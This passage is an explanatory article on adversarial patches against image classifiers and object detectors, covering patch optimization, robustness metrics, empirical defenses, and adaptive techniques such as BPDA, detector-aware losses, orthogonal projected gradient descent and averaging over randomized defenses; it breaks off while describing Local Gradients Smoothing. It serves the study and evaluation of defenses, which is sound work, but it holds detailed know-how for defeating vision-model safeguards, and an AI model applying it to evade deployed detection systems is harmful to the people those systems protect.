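# Adaptive attacks that broke empirical defenses against adversarial patches

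## Patches, defenses and the two ways to test them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a vision model fail. The patch may exist only in the image file, or the attacker may print it and stick it on a road sign, a shirt or a table. The models under attack are mostly neural networks, either image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, or object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object. Since 2018 researchers have proposed many ways to find and neutralize patches. Most of these are empirical defenses, which have no proof that they work. The only evidence for them is that they withstood the attacks someone tried, so the strength of that evidence depends heavily on which attacks were used.

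### Where patch attacks come from

Patches grew out of earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network changes its answer. In that work the attacker can change every pixel, but only a little, whereas a patch attacker can make any change within a confined region.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack in this form. Earlier physical attacks included printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition, but each pair was designed for one wearer's face. The new patch was universal, meaning that one patch works on almost any scene, and targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. In the best-known demonstration, a standard classifier called VGG16 labeled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the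 same table, it labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Anyone could compute such a sticker once and post it online for others to print.

A month later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) described a closely related attack in *LaVAN* (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise). They wanted to know how little of an image an attacker needs to alter, and were not interested in printing the patch. Their attack worked with about 2% of the pixels, none of them over the main object. By their reading, the patch of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions.

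Karmon and colleagues made two kinds of patch. The first was optimized for one image at one location, and when they shifted it by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence. The second was a universal patch, which they made by picking a random image from a set of 100 and a random location at every step of the optimization. With ordinary pixel values, a universal patch in the corner of an unseen image made the attacker's class the top answer in 74.1% of attempts. Someone could print and share a universal patch, but a single-image patch is a harder test of a defense because the attacker has more freedom when the patch doesn't have to work anywhere else.

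A hiding attack on an object detector uses a patch to make the detector miss something, typically the person wearing the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack, in which the detector mistakes the patch for a normal object and reports something that is not there.

### How an attacker optimizes a patch

Write $A(x,p,l)$ for the image that results from pasting patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$. In code this is a mask $m$, equal to 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere:

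$$A(x,p,l) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch replaces what was underneath it.

Brown and colleagues add a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and look for the patch that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(x,p,l,t))\right]$$

The attacker searches for the single patch that makes the target label $\hat y$ as probable as possible on average across many images, transformations and locations. Averaging over transformations is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and it is why the printed sticker still works when the camera angle changes.

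The attacker finds such a patch with gradients. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the errors. The plainest recipe comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, who called it the basic iterative method. Papers on patches usually call it the Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method, or IFGSM. Adapted to a patch on one image $x$ with true label $y$, it reads

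$$p_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p J(f(A(x,p_k,l)),y))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $J$ is a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. In each round, the attacker pastes the current patch, runs the model and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows whether brightening each patch pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any out-of-range values back to the valid range. This often takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

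Kurakin and colleagues also clipped each pixel to stay close to its original value, because they wanted the changes to be invisible. A patch attacker drops that limit. An attacker who wants a specific label takes steps that reduce the loss for that label, and Karmon and colleagues raise the target label's score and lower the current top label's score in the same step. In an attack that hides an object from a detector, the loss measures the detector's confidence that an object is present.

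All of this requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. The two founding papers attacked models that had no defense. When a defense is added, "white-box" becomes ambiguous, because an attacker can know every weight of the classifier but nothing about the filter in front of it.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only bound it

A claim that a model resists patches needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and point out that a defense claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For patches, the limits on capabilities are the patch's size and shape, its permitted locations and its permitted pixel values.

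Given those limits, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, define the quantity that a defender cares about, robust accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\min_{p,\,l}\;\mathbf{1}[f(A(x,p,l)) = y]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model still gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over every permitted patch at every permitted location, so an image scores 1 only if none of them makes the model mislabel it. The average over images is the share that are safe.

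Nobody can compute robust accuracy directly for a realistic model. A 42 by 42 patch fits into a 299 by 299 image at 66,564 locations, and at each one the attacker sets 5,292 color values. Researchers instead run an attack that tries some patches at some locations, then count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because the attack may miss patches that would fool the model, the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Chiang and colleagues stress that the bound can be very loose.

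A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that the image is robust. The optimizer may have stopped too early, or the defense may hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, which is called gradient masking. High accuracy under attack can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defense.

An easy way to improve an evaluation is to combine attacks image by image, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Suppose that among 100 images, one attack breaks numbers 1 to 30 and another breaks numbers 21 to 60. Separately, they leave accuracies of 70% and 60%. An attacker who can use both breaks 60 images, which leaves an accuracy of 40%. Even that is an upper bound on the defense's true accuracy under attack.

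Some papers use "robust accuracy" for an easier quantity. In *ImageNet-Patch*, a ready-made set of patched photographs, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) define it as the average accuracy over random placements of a fixed patch. If the patch works on an image at one placement in ten, that image contributes 0.9 to their figure but 0 to the minimum above.

### Two scores: ASR and AP

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the goal. Suppose a detector finds the person in 180 of 200 photographs. With a patch on each person, it misses 135 of those 180, so the ASR is 135/180, or 75%. If a defense reduces the misses to 27, the ASR falls to 15%. Some papers would also count the 20 people the detector missed without a patch, which gives 155 misses out of 200, or 77.5%. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies on whether an attack counts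 only if the model got the original input right.

The attacker's goal matters even more than the denominator. Pintor and colleagues tested targeted patches on GoogLeNet, an ordinary undefended classifier. GoogLeNet gave the attacker's chosen label on only 9.0% of the patched images, but its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%. The 9.0% ASR understates the patches' effect because it doesn't count images that were misclassified as something other than the chosen label.

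Average precision (AP) is the standard score for detectors. A detector assigns a confidence to every box, and its user sets the minimum confidence required. Raising this threshold reduces false boxes but misses more objects. AP summarizes the trade-off by averaging precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) over the levels of recall (the share of real objects found). The common variant AP@0.5 counts a box as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. In tests of hiding attacks, AP is measured for the attacked object, usually a person, and a higher AP after the attack means a better defense.

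Chiang and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" to mean accuracy under attack, so a higher value is better for the defender. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, uses the same phrase for the share of adversarial images that fool the classifier, so a higher value is worse for the defender.

### What the defenses do

Most empirical patch defenses process the image before the model sees it. They differ in how they recognize a patch.

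*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) introduced gradient smoothing, a defense based on the observation that neighboring pixel values differ sharply inside a patch. It measures those differences (the image's gradient, not the gradient an attacker follows) and dims the pixels in the blocks where the differences are largest.

Hayes's saliency masking defense maps how strongly each pixel influences the predicted label. It treats an unusually dense cluster of influential pixels as a patch and blanks that area.

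Learned patch detection uses a separate network, trained on images that contain patches, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. The system then blanks or fills those pixels and passes the edited image to the model.

Purification defenses repaint or regenerate image content to try to turn the patch into harmless background. They often use a generative model trained on ordinary pictures.

A certified defense, by contrast, comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

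The empirical families share a weakness. Each relies on some property of earlier patches, such as sharp edges or concentrated influence, that attackers had no reason to avoid. Patches may not even have the property reliably. Brown and colleagues thought that patches work by being far more salient to the network than real objects, which is roughly what saliency masking needs. But Karmon and colleagues examined the gradients over their own patched images and found that these often did not point to the patch as the main cause of the error, and sometimes hardly pointed to it at all. Their measure of influence differs from the one Hayes uses, so this is not a refutation, but it suggests that an attacker may have some room to evade saliency masking.

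### Static and adaptive attacks

If $D$ is the defense, the protected system is $f(D(x))$. A static attack optimizes the patch against $f$ alone and then tests the finished patch on $f(D(\cdot))$. An adaptive attack optimizes the patch against $f(D(\cdot))$ or otherwise uses knowledge of $D$ in the search. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker begins after the defender has completely specified the defense, and can attack again if the defender then changes something.

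Defense papers have often reported static results, in part because static tests take little computation. Pintor and colleagues optimized each patch in their collection with 5,000 passes over 20 images and three models, or 300,000 gradient computations. After doing this for ten patches, they could test 127 models without any further optimization. Zheng and colleagues offer 94 patches on 94,000 images for others to reuse. Reuse also makes defenses easier to compare, because all of them are tested on the same images. An adaptive attack has to start over for each defense, which takes human work as well as computation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this work cannot be automated. By their account, the share of defenses with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, though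 these figures cover defenses against adversarial examples in general, not patches specifically.

A patch is less effective against a system it was not made for, even when that system has no defense. Pintor and colleagues optimized their patches on three models, including ResNet18 but not GoogLeNet. Both classifiers score 69.7% on clean images, but under the patches ResNet18 drops to 28.9% and GoogLeNet only to 46.9%. Part of that gap may come from the architectures, but none of it comes from a defense. Putting a filter in front of a model also changes the system, and a static test cannot separate real protection from the same kind of mismatch. Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a preliminary check, less accurate than attacking the target model directly.

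Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows which defense is running, even though a real attacker may not. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, but the algorithm itself does not qualify. In their view, a defense has to survive static attacks, but passing such a test is "of very limited utility" as evidence. That seems right for patches too, and the earliest patch defenses later failed against attackers who took them into account.

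The term "white-box" does not show whether a paper's test was static or adaptive. Hayes gives the attacker white-box access to the classifier, but considers attackers who know about the defense separately from those who don't. Zheng and colleagues call their reusable dataset a white-box setting because they made the patches by attacking the same detectors they tested. The optimization did not include the defenses, so those patches are static in this report's terms.

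Accuracy under an adaptive attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as with any other attack. Adaptive attacks can also be hard to build, because plain IFGSM needs a usable gradient through both $D$ and $f$. If $D$ blocks the gradient, the attacker uses a differentiable stand-in (BPDA). If $D$ makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, and if it raises an alarm, the attacker adds a penalty for detection to the loss.

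## How an attacker takes a defense into account

An attacker who knows that a defense filters the model's input still wants to run the same optimization loop, but the gradient now has to pass through the defense, and many defenses make it zero, random or misleading. Researchers developed the three standard ways to recover a useful gradient while studying faint perturbations spread over a whole image. These methods carry over to patches with little change because they deal with the processing between the image and the model, regardless of which pixels the attacker controls. In this section, a "white-box" attacker knows the defense as well as the model, including the defense's weights, its thresholds and the distribution of any random choices, but not the particular draw the defender will use.

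### Gradient masking

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the classifier sees it. Pixels at 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0.25, so the classifier's output is the same for either value, and its derivative with respect to the pixel's original value is zero. The derivative stays zero up to 0.375, where the rounded value jumps to 0.5 and the derivative doesn't exist. IFGSM moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the patch never changes.

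Thresholding has the same effect. A patch detector that marks a block of pixels when some measurement exceeds a cutoff outputs 0 or 1, and a slightly different patch almost always gets the same output. Let $M(x)$ be the resulting mask, equal to 1 where the detector suspects a patch. The defended image is

$$D(x) = (1-M(x))\odot x$$

Since $M$ is flat nearly everywhere, the derivative of an output pixel with respect to the matching input pixel is 1 where the defense keeps the pixel and 0 where it blanks it. If the mask covers the whole patch, the gradient is zero at every pixel the attacker can change, so the attacker can't use it to make the patch less conspicuous.

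Defenses like these cause gradient masking. The standard example is defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around the training images. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge note in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from close to 100% to 0.5%. If the attacker instead takes gradients of the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, the success rate returns to almost 100% on the same network.

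Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Rounding and masking produce shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. Random choices produce stochastic gradients, because each run gives the gradient for only one random draw. A long chain of network evaluations can make the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation to the image, a problem that also occurs with purification by diffusion models.

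They also list checks that should make an evaluator suspicious if they fail. Many small steps should beat one large step, and an attack with gradients should beat one without. Random guessing should not find adversarial images that gradient descent misses. A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should always succeed. For patches, an unlimited budget would mean letting the patch cover the entire image. If a classifier still gives the right label most of the time, the attack is not working, since nothing of the original picture is left to recognize. The three authors acknowledge that passing all these checks doesn't rule out gradient masking.

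### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker picks a differentiable function $h$ that roughly imitates the defense $D$. On the forward pass the image goes through the real defense. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the derivative of $h$ where the derivative of $D$ should be:

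$$\nabla_x f(D(x)) \;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

Here $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. The simplest stand-in is the identity, $h(x)=x$. $J_h$ is then the identity matrix, so the attacker evaluates the model's gradient at the defended image. This is reasonable when the defense returns an image close to its input, as JPEG compression and most denoising filters do.

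For example, suppose a defense rounds a single-pixel image $x$ to $z$, and the attack succeeds when the attacker's score, $2z-1$, is positive. The pixel starts at 0.3, where the true gradient is zero, so plain gradient ascent leaves it unchanged. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient is 2 at every step, and the attacker raises $x$ by 0.1 each time.

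| Step | $x$ | $z$ after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | +0.5 |

The score doesn't improve at steps 2 and 3, but the stand-in keeps the pixel moving until it crosses the next jump. This is why BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack.

Running the real defense on the forward pass matters because an attacker who replaced the rounding on both passes would compute $2x-1$, see a score of +0.2 at $x=0.6$ and stop. The real system still gives 0 there, so the attack would have failed without the attacker noticing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in experiments that replacing the defense on both passes was many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

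When a defense changes the form of its input, the attacker cannot use the identity function as a stand-in for it and has to build a closer approximation. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The stand-in replaces each of these digits with a value that rises gradually once the pixel passes that digit's threshold. The defenders' own attack, designed for the encoded inputs, left the classifier at 50% accuracy. BPDA with this stand-in reduced accuracy to 1%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much.

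BPDA also gets past defenses that are differentiable in principle but too deep to differentiate in practice. PixelDefend, an early purification defense, uses a generative model to redraw the image pixel by pixel. Its designers dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and reported 46% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 9%. It succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, a similar defense tested on handwritten digits.

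Approximating the defense by the identity when computing gradients is hard to justify if the defense finds and masks a patch. $D(x)$ is close to $x$ over most of the picture but not inside the patch, which is the only place where the attacker needs a gradient. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues met this problem with Local Gradients Smoothing and a related defense that paints over the suspected patch. They used the identity for the thresholds. For the clipping and painting steps, they passed the gradient through only where the defense had left a pixel usable, and set it to zero elsewhere. This approximates the defense more closely, but it gives the attacker no gradient at the blanked pixels, so they also needed an extra loss term.

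Tramèr and colleagues consider BPDA a last resort. The paper proposing one defense they examined included an adaptive attack whose loss had four weighted parts, two of them non-differentiable and handled with BPDA. The defense relied on the assumption that no image could both keep its label under random noise and lie close to the boundary between two labels, so they discarded that attack and looked for such an image. They made a high-confidence adversarial image and then did a binary search along the line between it and the original. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

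### Adding the detector to the loss

BPDA can fail completely when the defense removes suspicious pixels. Suppose the score is still $2z-1$, but the defense now sets any pixel above 0.8 to zero, and the attack starts at $x=1.0$. Then $z=0$ and the score is −1. With the identity as stand-in, the gradient is again +2, so the attacker tries to raise $x$, but clipping to the valid range returns it to 1.0 at every step. The identity correctly models how a brighter pixel would help the attacker if it got through, but leaves out the cutoff.

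A detector-aware loss supplies what is missing:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{detect}}$$

The attacker minimizes $L$. The first term falls as the model gets closer to the wrong answer, the second falls as the input gets closer to passing the detector, and the weight $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. In the example, suppose $L_{\text{task}}=-(2z-1)$ and the penalty is $5\times\max(0,\,x-0.8)$. At $x=1.0$, the task term (with BPDA) has a slope of −2 and the penalty has a slope of +5. The total slope is +3, so the attacker now lowers $x$. Two steps of 0.1 bring it to 0.8, where the mask no longer fires, $z=0.8$ and the score is +0.6.

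Another step would take the pixel back up to 0.9, because the penalty is flat at 0.8 and below. An attacker therefore keeps the best patch found along the way, which may not be the last one. The weight also has to be large enough, since with $\lambda=1$ the total slope would be −1 and $x$ would stay at 1.0. An evaluator who tried only that weight could report in good faith that the defense had withstood an adaptive attack.

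The standard early work on such losses is by Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who attacked detectors of adversarial images. One detector flagged an image if the network's internal features for it were unlike those of training images with the same label. They added a penalty of the same form as the one above:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0)$$

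The detector uses kernel density estimation (KDE) to measure how typical an image is, and $\epsilon$ is set so that the penalty disappears once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. The attack first fooled the classifier alone, then started from that result to evade the detector, so each phase could use a different weight. It worked on handwritten digits, though the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. A patch attacker doesn't need to hide the change, so a defense that only makes it more visible gives little protection against patches.

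To attack detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", which gets the top score exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network then has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They kept the extra score on roughly the same scale as the others, because no single weight can balance the parts of the loss if one of them varies by several orders of magnitude. In their experience, attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a defense look much stronger than it is.

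An extra term in the attacker's objective can also impose constraints that the attack doesn't need to meet. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defense that has a separate detector for each class but uses only the detector for the predicted class. The defenders' adaptive attack tried to fool all the detectors at once and left 30% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, attacked only that class's detector, and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy to 11%.

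### When the two goals conflict

Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because the right value is unknown in advance and may change during the search. If the detector gets too much weight, the patch evades it but doesn't fool the model, and if it gets too little, the patch fools the model but is detected. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, use the term "perturbation waste" for when an attacker uses up the perturbation budget on a goal already met while the other remains unmet.

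The first remedy, selective gradient descent, uses the two losses separately instead of adding them, so the attacker has no weight to tune. At each step, the attacker follows the gradient of the task loss if the model does not yet give the target label, and the gradient of the detector's score $g$ if it does.

Steps toward one goal can still undo progress on the other, since the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. For a step on the task loss,

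$$\nabla L^{\perp} = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla g$$

and for a step on the detector, the two gradients swap roles. (The published formula has the projection the other way round, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats it in that form, but both describe the step given here.)

With two pixels, suppose $\nabla L=(3,1)$ and $\nabla g=(-2,1)$. Their dot product is −5, so a small step along $-\nabla L$ reduces the task loss but raises the detector's score, making detection more likely. The formula gives $(3,1)+(-2,1)=(1,2)$. The dot product of $(1,2)$ with $\nabla g$ is zero, so for small steps the detector's score doesn't change. Its dot product with $\nabla L$ is 5, compared with 10 for the original step, so the task loss falls half as much.

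Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.01 and the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Earlier evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
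| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

The orthogonal attack sometimes does worse than the simpler method. Against Dense Layer Analysis it did less than half as well, so an evaluation that used only it would have considerably overstated that detector's strength. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the orthogonal attack blindly.

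Against a patch defense that masks, a selective attacker also needs to check the classifier's score on the unmasked image. A detector that rejects images leaves the classifier's answer visible, so the attacker can check the two goals separately. A mask changes the image before the classifier sees it, and the attack then appears to fail at the task even when the only problem is detection. In the example with the cutoff at 0.8, an attacker who checked the masked score at $x=1.0$ would see −1, work on the task and stay stuck. The unmasked pixel scores +1, so an attacker who checked that score would turn to the detector and lower $x$. The orthogonal step would be useless in this example, because with a single pixel the two gradients lie on the same line and nothing remains after the projection.

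### Averaging over the defense's random choices

Some defenses resize the image by a random amount, drop random pixels or add noise. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw gets a patch suited to that draw, and the defender will use another. The remedy is to optimize the average. If $r$ stands for the defense's random choices and $x_p$ for the image with patch $p$, then

$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(D_r(x_p)))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_p\,L(f(D_{r_i}(x_p)))$$

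where the $r_i$ are independent draws. This is Expectation over Transformation with the defense's randomness in the place of camera angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Their 3D-printed turtle came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to $n$. An attack with 1,000 steps and 10 draws per step needs 10,000 gradient computations, and the error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Attackers can reduce the computation by reusing draws. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 rendered views of an object at each step but reused up to 80% of them from the step before, so as few as 8 were new. An attacker making a universal patch already averages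 over many images, and can use a new draw for each image without computing more gradients.

Averaging over a few random draws is often enough to break a defense. One defense switched off random neurons, and its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner brought its accuracy to 0% by averaging over 10 draws. Another defense randomly resized and then padded each image, with 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers optimized an attack against a small fixed set of these and reported 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more to be "computationally impossible". But an attacker can avoid overfitting to a fixed set by drawing new combinations throughout the attack, without trying them all. That attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times it was tested.

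When a defense is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker applies BPDA to each random draw and averages the resulting gradients. Omitting either step can make the defense look stronger than it is. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging and reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 15%.

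When a defense is randomized, an attack's success also depends on which quantity the attacker averages over the random draws. Define the margin as the target label's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when the margin is positive. Suppose the defense has two equally likely draws. Patch A has margins of +3 and −1, and patch B has +0.5 on both. A succeeds half the time and B always succeeds. An attacker who maximizes the mean margin would still choose A, because its +3 on one draw outweighs its −1 on the other and gives a mean of +1, compared with +0.5 for B.

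A cap on the margin solves this. The loss that Carlini and Wagner use for each draw is

$$\ell = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the target. Once the margin exceeds $\kappa$, a larger one earns nothing more. With $\kappa=0.5$, patch A has losses of −0.5 and +1, an average of +0.25, while patch B averages −0.5. Lower is better, so the attacker now picks B. The log-probability in the original EOT objective has a similar effect, because it levels off as the probability approaches 1. With only two classes it averages −0.68 for A and −0.47 for B, which also puts B ahead.

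Carlini and Wagner needed this loss to beat a detector that ran the network 30 times with random neurons switched off and raised an alarm if the answers disagreed. Their first attack used the merged classifier described above, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then removed the detector from the loss and searched for images that the network gave the target label under many random choices of which neurons to switch off. Because the answers agreed, the detector had no disagreement to flag, and 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had published only the first attack, the defense would have looked moderately strong against attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

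Averaging over a defense's randomness doesn't fix an attack that has the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how far the logits shift. Its designers had already tried averaging over the noise (EOT), with little success, because the attack produced images on which the classifier was abnormally confident, and the detector caught those too. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized images to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none when they also averaged the new objective over the noise.

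### When gradients still fail

If no stand-in gives a useful gradient, the attacker can train a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates the defense, or the whole defended system, closely enough for its gradients to work on the original. The steganalysis detector in the table above counts rounded differences between neighboring pixels, which has no useful derivative. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of the count, trained a small network on it and used that network's gradients to attack the exact version, which gave the 98.8%. For this test they had rebuilt the detector with a neural network instead of the original ensemble of classifiers, so the figure applies to the features and not to the full published system. A surrogate can also help diagnose gradient masking. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), the attack takes directions from a second model that doesn't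 mask its gradients. If these directions work better than the target's own, the target is probably masking its gradients.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial input entirely on a substitute model, then applies it to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a one-step gradient attack failed when aimed directly at a distilled network, but succeeded when computed on an undistilled substitute. Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors in a similar way, by training their own copy on separate data. For one of the detectors built as an extra class, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the defender's version.

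*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer can evade any defense that hides gradients without correcting the wrong predictions, which seems too strong in practice. Tramèr and colleagues point out that success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and that a substitute with the same architecture but trained from a different starting point may not be close enough. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. A static patch test is also a transfer attack, so it has the same limitation.

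The remaining option is to query the defended system and use only its outputs. The rounding example shows why this works when the derivative is zero. The score is −0.5 at $x=0.2$ and 0 at $x=0.4$. Dividing the change in score by the distance between the points gives a slope of 2.5, close to the 2 that BPDA used. The two points must lie on different sides of a jump, because otherwise the slope is again zero, as it is between 0.29 and 0.31.

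For a whole image, the search takes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues used it on a network whose designers had deliberately made its output jump with every tiny change in the input. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million perturbed copies per image, and accuracy dropped from 50% to 0.16%. The Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* uses even less information, only the final label. Because it doesn't use gradients, it worked about as well on defensively distilled networks as on ordinary ones.

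## Independent re-tests on image classifiers: Local Gradients Smoothing and Digital Watermarking

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues searched for published defenses against patches and found two: Digital Watermarking, Hayes's saliency masking defense, and Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS). They had designed neither defense and reproduced the original results before attacking, so their re-test is a good example of how much a static attack can miss. Their white-box attacker knows the classifier and every step of the defense.

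### Digital Watermarking

Hayes compared a patch to a watermark stamped on a photograph and borrowed methods from image restoration to remove it. In the easy version of the problem, the defender already knows where the patch is and fills the area in from its surroundings. In the realistic version, which Hayes calls "blind", the defense has to find the patch first:

1. Run the classifier and note the label it predicts.
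2. Compute a saliency map, which is the gradient of the network's output for that label with respect to every pixel. (Hayes uses guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)
3. Mark every pixel whose saliency exceeds a threshold.
4. Close small gaps between marked pixels, then drop any marked region below a minimum area.
5. Turn the remaining marked pixels black and classify the image again.

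The published pseudocode reverses the comparison in step 3, but Hayes's text describes the procedure given here. The procedure is based on the idea that influential pixels are fairly scattered in an ordinary photograph, whereas a patch that decides the label on its own produces a dense cluster of them.

Hayes tested the blind defense with VGG19 on 400 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The patches came from Karmon and colleagues' attack and covered 2% of the image. When the attacker aimed for a particular label with 90% confidence, the defense restored 98.0% of the successfully attacked images. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, it restored only 63.0%, and this fell to 40.3% for patches covering 5% of the image and 13.6% for patches covering 25%. Hayes attributes the difference to the untargeted attack stopping as soon as the label changes, which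 leaves a weaker signal in the saliency map and makes the patch harder to detect.

The defense also damages clean images, because the most salient region of an image without a patch is often the object itself. It made the classifier mislabel 12% of clean images and lowered VGG19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%, about the level of a much shallower network from the same family.

Hayes considered an attacker who knows about the defense but not its thresholds. Hayes argues that running the targeted attack directly against the defended classifier doesn't work, because the mask covers the patch as soon as the marked region gets too large, and the attacker then gets no more information to optimize with. The modified attack still changed 2% of the pixels but scattered them so that no dense cluster formed. The defense restored 91.2% of attacked images when the pixels were spread over 5% of the image,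 29.9% when they were spread over 25%, and 4.6% when they could go anywhere.

Hayes concluded that the defense was sufficient against existing localized attacks and failed only when the attacker had more room. But the scattering attack tests only one way around the defense, one that a compact patch can't use. Hayes never tried to get a gradient past the mask while keeping the patch in one place.

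### Local Gradients Smoothing

LGS doesn't need the classifier to find a patch. Naseer and colleagues start from the image itself and measure how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally ($a$) and vertically ($b$):

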